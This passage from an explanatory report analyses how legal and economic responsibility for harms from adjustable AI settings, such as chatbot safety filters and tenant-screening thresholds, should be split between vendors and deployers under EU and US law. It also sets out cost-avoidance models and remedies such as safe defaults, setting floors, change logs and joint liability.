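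| Some normal uses are safe without the filter | Yes, with trained staff checking the results | Yes on Smith's reading, because the hospital's use counts; doubtful if the court looks at how customers normally use the chatbot |
| Can weigh the risk for its own use | Yes | Probably not, without testing or expert advice |

The vendor could rely on the exception if a hospital patient were harmed, but probably not against the woman. Even without the exception, she would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective, and the vendor had supplied it with the filter on, whereas Thomas Built Buses did not include its alarm by default. Her best argument would be that the vendor had a better design available, with separate switches for product-safety questions and self-harm, which would have let the shop help the dog owner without exposing the woman to harm.

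In Minnesota, the vendor would also need to show that the filter interfered with uses that didn't need it. The blocked notes and the question about the dog are evidence of that. So the stricter rule might not change the result for either customer, although it would matter a good deal for a protection that has no drawback when left on.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the heaviest duties to the "provider", which is usually the vendor. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. Tenant screening isn't listed by name, but a product that rates prospective tenants' creditworthiness may fall under the credit entry.

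The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test and document it, write instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs the deployer controls for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses such a system to make decisions about them.

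Article 25 lists three ways in which a deployer can become a provider:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that moves the cutoff on a purchased credit model, within the range the provider planned for, should remain a deployer. A modification is substantial only if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. So a vendor that lets customers choose any cutoff from 1 to 99 has to be able to show that the system complies across that whole range. But a shop that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it probably can't meet.

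These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Can a vendor exclude the risky uses?

Whether a system falls under the listed high-risk uses depends largely on the intended purpose its provider defines. A vendor can therefore write "not for use in hiring" in its instructions. If a customer uses the product to rank applicants anyway, the customer becomes the provider. The original vendor would normally have to supply information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly banned turning the system into a high-risk one.

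This is reasonable for a company that sells a tool for summarising documents and can't prepare for everything customers might do with it. But it also gives vendors an incentive to exclude uses on paper. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A vendor whose product isn't high-risk has no such duty under the Act, so by excluding hiring it may avoid having to study what happens when employers use the product for hiring anyway.

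The Act limits this tactic by counting sales material and promotional statements as part of the intended purpose. A vendor can't rely on its manual if its salespeople demonstrate the product by ranking CVs. The outcome is less clear if the sales team never mentions hiring but the vendor can see from its own records that a third of its customers use the product for it. The vendor could reasonably argue from the Act's wording that it never intended this use. A regulator might disagree if the vendor had also built a CV template or answered customers' questions about ranking applicants.

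American product law is stricter on this point. Bobcat argued that its bucket was for moving soil, not knocking down trees. Rivera replied that in New York a manufacturer is also liable for injuries from uses it didn't intend but could reasonably have foreseen.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has also rewritten its law on compensation for defective products. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

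The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. This removes the main doubt about the garden-shop example. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, so a line in the instructions helps a vendor less here than under the AI Act. Blycha and colleagues note that the court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. If it is foreseeable that a small shop will switch off a poorly labelled filter, the woman could argue that the label and the single switch were part of the defect.

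Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The directive restricts this defence for software that remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. Suppose the vendor learns in March that the chatbot gives out lethal doses even with its filter on, and someone is hurt in June because the vendor hasn't issued a fix. The vendor can't avoid liability by proving that the previous year's version was safe by the standards of the time. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers will find it especially hard to argue that the product was no longer under its control.

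A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, and that liability doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the shop, contributed to the harm. The vendor may be able to recover money from the shop afterwards, and a clause like OpenAI's, which makes customers cover claims about their applications, could matter then. But the woman wouldn't have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute, or bear the loss if the shop had no money.

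She would still have to prove a defect. If the vendor had given the shop a clear warning, separate switches and a safe default, a court might find that the chatbot was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and that the shop alone was at fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial loss aren't enough for a claim. Someone denied a flat or a loan because of a faulty score therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the defect was obvious and the vendor could easily have fixed it.

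### Three US state laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously and so was to blame. It would bind both the chatbot's vendor and the garden shop. Defendants may still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault, so the vendor could blame the shop for switching off the filter, and the shop could blame the vendor in turn. The state's hiring regulations go further for job applicants, because a vendor can count as an employer's agent under them.

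Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required both vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Vendors must give deployers documentation about systems used in important decisions. Deployers must tell people about the system, explain an unfavourable result and offer a human review. The vendor therefore owes its duty to the deployer, and the person affected has to get an explanation from the deployer.

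Mills reported that Connecticut's 2026 law applies to employers when they hire and bars them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer there can't defend itself against a rejected applicant's claim by saying that the vendor's software ranked her last, even if the employer never changed a setting and couldn't check the ranking.

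## How should settings and responsibility be divided?

Economists who study accident law argue that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) made this idea central to its test for strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it wasn't careless. The aim is to keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). The principle doesn't settle who deserves blame, but a company that could easily have prevented a harm usually deserves some, so the economic and moral answers often agree.

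### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same product, and it causes an average of $8,000 of harm a year at each one. A fix would prevent 75% of that harm, saving $6,000 per deployer, or $6 million in all. The vendor can fix the product once for $2 million, or each deployer can make its own fix for $5,000.

| Who takes care | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net result |
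|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, once for everyone | $2 million | $6 million | Gain of $4 million |
| Each deployer separately | $5 million | $6 million | Gain of $1 million |
| The vendor, if it has to test at every site | $7 million | $6 million | Loss of $1 million |

The last row differs only in assuming that the fix must be tested on local records before it works. If testing would cost the vendor $7,000 per site and each deployer $5,000, the deployers should do it. CrimSAFE's category that mixed vandalism with traffic accidents is a problem the vendor can fix once for all its customers, because CoreLogic could split the category for every landlord at the same time. Checking whether a filter handles a forum's slang correctly is more like the last row.

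According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic studies of AI liability tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as the gap between what developers and operators know widens. This fits a score with a hidden formula better than it fits criminal records that a landlord can read. Some risks also arise in the deployer's own operations. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) gives the example of a driver who gets into a car park with a fake number plate, and makes the car park's operator responsible for preventing this.

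Under Judge Learned Hand's similar formula for negligence, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the first version of the example, a court that applied this formula to each company alone would find them all careless. If they all then took care, they would spend $7 million to prevent little more than $6 million of harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger avoid this by asking what each additional precaution achieves. Once the vendor has fixed the product, only $2,000 of harm remains at each deployer, so spending another $5,000 there would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

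Splitting liability can work worse than assigning all of it to the wrong party. Suppose the law makes the vendor pay for a quarter of the harm and the deployers for the rest. The vendor would have to spend $2 million to avoid $1.5 million in liability, and each deployer would have to spend $5,000 to avoid $4,500, so none of them acts. If the deployers were liable for all of the harm, they would at least make their fix, even though it costs more in total than the vendor's.

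### Why bargaining may fail

The companies could solve that problem by agreement. If each deployer paid the vendor an extra $1,000 for a safer product, the vendor would have enough reason to build it, and all the companies would be better off.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a vendor negotiates fees with competing deployers. If lawmakers move some of the existing liability from the deployers to the vendor, the vendor raises its fees, and neither the vendor nor the deployers change how much they spend on safety. A law that shifts liability to the vendor might therefore change little besides the fees. But this result assumes that the companies already bear the cost of the harm and can bargain over it.

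Even in Tsoy's model, the vendor may spend too little on safety. It pays for the work before negotiating with each deployer, so it recovers only part of what the work is worth to them. In the example, a vendor fix would save fully liable deployers the $5 million they would otherwise spend on their own fixes. If the vendor recovered only 30% of that in fees, it would collect $1.5 million for a fix costing $2 million, so it wouldn't build it. The deployers would be willing to pay more between them, but a thousand customers negotiating separately will struggle to arrange it.

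The people affected aren't party to these negotiations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between the companies but leave out the person harmed. If a rejected tenant can't successfully sue anyone, her loss costs neither company anything, so they have nothing to bargain about. She can't offer to pay for a better threshold, because she probably learns about the product only after it has counted against her. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that deployers check AI systems too little when they bear only a fraction of the cost to society, and that this fraction shrinks when harm is delayed or spread thinly.

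Some deployers also can't pay damages in full. Suppose the $8,000 of expected harm is a 1% chance of an $800,000 claim, and the deployer owns only $200,000. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $2,000. A fix that removes 75% of the risk is worth $1,500 to it, so it won't spend $5,000 on its own fix or $2,000 on its share of the vendor's. A thousand such deployers would together offer at most $1.5 million for a $2 million fix that prevents $6 million of harm.

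### Seven remedies

Vendors could adopt most of the following remedies themselves, and regulators could require them.

| Remedy | Failure it prevents | Useful freedom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | A customer removes protection that almost every use needs | Rare legitimate uses that need less protection |
| Safe default | A customer never looks at the setting | Almost none, since the customer can change it |
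| Limited range | A customer chooses an extreme value in either direction | Values that suit a few unusual customers |
| Setting released only with local test results | A customer changes a setting without knowing its effect | Quick changes, and changes by customers with little data |
| Record of who changed what | Each company blames the other and nobody can check | The freedom to experiment informally |
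| Vendor monitoring | A harmful pattern appears only across many customers, or a customer breaks its promises | Some privacy for customers and the people in their files |
| Joint liability with repayment | The injured person goes unpaid because one company has no money | The vendor's freedom to sell without checking its customers |

Safe defaults should usually be the first choice because they have few drawbacks. Where a customer has a reason to choose the harmful value, as EviCore's insurers did, a floor or a limited range is better. A range can also stop a customer from being too strict, for example by preventing a support forum from blocking everyone who mentions self-harm.

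A regulator that imposes a safety floor has to decide which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak floor on deployers alone can make products less safe. In a simple case of the paper's model, each unit of safety brings in 4 of revenue, which the vendor and deployer share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product has two and the vendor makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If the deployer must ensure that the product has at least 1.6 units, the vendor can add none, leave the deployer to add all 1.6, and make 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is more than it made from the safer product.

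Tsoy doesn't find this effect in a model with competing deployers and different costs, where minimum standards never reduce total safety spending. No one has checked either model against a real market, so it is hard to say how often a minimum standard would backfire. But Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, which makes regulating deployers alone seem unnecessarily risky.

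Requiring local test results makes sense for settings whose effect depends on the customer's own applicants or patients. For example, tenant-screening software could keep its default threshold until a landlord had tested the new one on past tenancies and seen how many reliable tenants it would have rejected. Small landlords don't have enough records for this, so the vendor would have to let them pool their data or use results from similar customers. A hospital facing a sudden outbreak can't wait for test results, but the software could allow a change that expires after a few days.

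Records make it possible to find the cause of harm, though they don't prevent it directly. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a CV reader, a ranking model and an employer's threshold may each seem fair alone but discriminate when combined. They recommend logging the software version, thresholds, manual overrides and vendor updates. Suppose a landlord raised its threshold on 3 March, the vendor updated its model on 10 March, and rejections doubled on 11 March. Anyone who saw only a log of the landlord's changes would blame the landlord instead of the vendor.

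Sharma and Molamohammadi also want contracts to state who must fix what, how quickly and at whose expense, because the company legally required to correct discrimination may lack the technical means. An employer, for example, can't retrain a vendor's model.

Written instructions need records as well. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for decision rules that employees write into AI agents' instructions and that have no owner, version history or tests. For example, an employee might tell an agent to send all claims over $5,000 to a manager. A year after she leaves, nobody may know why the limit is $5,000 or whether the agent still applies it.

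Vendor monitoring can catch problems while the system is running. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends that reviewers have immediate access to logs and perhaps the power to suspend a system, because checking paperwork afterwards can become a formality. The vendor might need only totals, such as the share of applicants rejected at each threshold, and could leave applicants' files with the customer. Customers also need information from the vendor, but small ones can rarely insist on it. UK financial rules help by requiring banks and similar firms to secure cooperation and access to data from their IT suppliers, and suppliers have responded by offering special terms. But if every country wrote such rules for AI vendors, the rules could easily contradict one another.

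### When one company can't pay

Suppose a tenant wins $100,000 in damages, and the court puts 40% of the fault on the vendor and 60% on a landlord that has gone bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share, so she gets $40,000. Under joint liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the vendor, which may then claim $60,000 from the landlord but will probably recover little of it. Either the tenant or the vendor bears the loss of the landlord's share, and neither was at fault for it, but the vendor chose to do business with the landlord and can spread the loss across its customers.

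How juries divide fault can also affect how much victims recover. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with AI. Of these jurors, 36% put some of the fault on the AI itself. When told that an AI system can't be legally at fault, jurors moved that blame to the AI's user or the victim, instead of the company running the system, in 27% to 73% of the affected cases, depending on the measure. Under proportionate liability, victims would recover less if fault shifted to a user with no money, so the paper proposes joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It leaves vendors and deployers to divide liability between themselves by contract, which is adequate only if whichever company the victim sues can pay.

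The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, instead requires courts to divide fault for discrimination between vendors and deployers according to each one's part in it. The law creates no new joint liability. It also voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's own discrimination, unless the vendor met its documentation duties and the deployer used the product in a way the vendor never intended. That could defeat a broad indemnity like OpenAI's.

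The same law makes vendors liable only for uses they intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. A landlord who moves Linden's slider to "strict" is using the product as Linden designed it, so Linden probably couldn't escape liability by blaming the landlord's setting. Vendors must also notify customers of updates, including changed defaults, that are likely to affect results. A rejected applicant can ask for the product's name, version and developer. That right would have spared Carmen Arroyo some of her search, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

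### Would vendors remove useful settings or leave the market?

A vendor that has to pay for the harm a setting causes might remove the setting even if customers need it. Suppose an adjustable look-back period is worth $3 million to landlords and causes $1 million of harm. A fully liable vendor that earns only $400,000 from the feature would remove it, and $2 million of net benefit would be lost. The vendor could keep the feature by charging more for it, preferably with higher prices for harsher values, so that landlords who choose those values pay for the added risk.

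The law could also give vendors a way to limit their liability. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* suggests that developers should escape liability only if they disclose enough about what went into their systems. A vendor that lets customers change settings would also have to provide a sensible default and show customers the effect of each value. A landlord, rather than Harrow, could then be liable for an unusually strict threshold, while Linden would remain liable until it had tested its slider.

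Some vendors might still leave. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many American manufacturers withdrew products because liability insurance had become so expensive. But they also give an example in which leaving is the right result. An activity is worth 100, proper care costs 80, and the activity still causes 30 of harm. If the company pays only when it is careless, it takes care and keeps a profit of 20, although society loses 10. Under strict liability, the company stops the activity because it would have to pay for the harm as well.

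Withdrawal is more worrying when the product benefits people who don't pay for it. If liability drove CrimSAFE's filter off the market and landlords went back to reading every record, some applicants with old or minor convictions would lose their chance of a flat. A court or legislature should consider that loss before making the vendor pay for every bad rejection.

### Would deployers become careless?

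As with copyright claims, a deployer has little reason to take care if the vendor always pays. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes how fully insured users may likewise put AI agents to work where mistakes do more damage. This is a serious objection to making the vendor solely liable, especially for harm that only local checks can prevent.

Joint liability avoids much of this problem because the vendor can reclaim the deployer's share, so the deployer still pays for its own mistakes if it has the money. If it doesn't, the vendor has a reason to refuse the sale or require insurance first. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly suggests that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before they can operate.

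The insurance has to cost less for deployers that take care. In the earlier example, an insurer might charge the deployer $8,000 a year without local testing and $2,000 with it. The deployer would then save $6,000 on insurance by spending $5,000 on testing, even if it owned almost nothing. This works only if the insurer can check that the testing happened. The premium could still be too much for a widow who lets one floor of her house. The vendor could offer her a cheaper version with fixed, tested settings, which she might well prefer.

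### Questions for judging one setting

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Four questions help apply this in practice, and they also cover the parties' incentives.

1. **Who knows the risk, or could find out most cheaply?** That party should do the testing and share the results.
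2. **Who can change the setting, and who can change the options?** Each should answer for its own choice.
3. **Who profits from the risky value?** If it is the party that sets the value, a safe default won't be enough.
4. **Who sees the harm?** If neither company does, someone has to measure it deliberately.

Nobody knows the risk of Linden's slider yet, but Linden could test it once for all its customers. The landlord chooses "strict", but Linden chose to offer that setting without figures. Both profit, the landlord from fewer unpaid rents and Linden from the sale. This suggests that Linden should test the slider and limit its range, and that the landlord should be responsible for the value it picks within that range.

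Better testing before the sale wouldn't fully solve the problem raised by the last question. A landlord sees every tenant who stops paying but never learns which rejected families would have paid. This experience will keep pushing even an honest landlord towards "strict". A landlord with 2,000 flats could correct for this by accepting a few applicants just below its threshold each year and seeing how many pay their rent.
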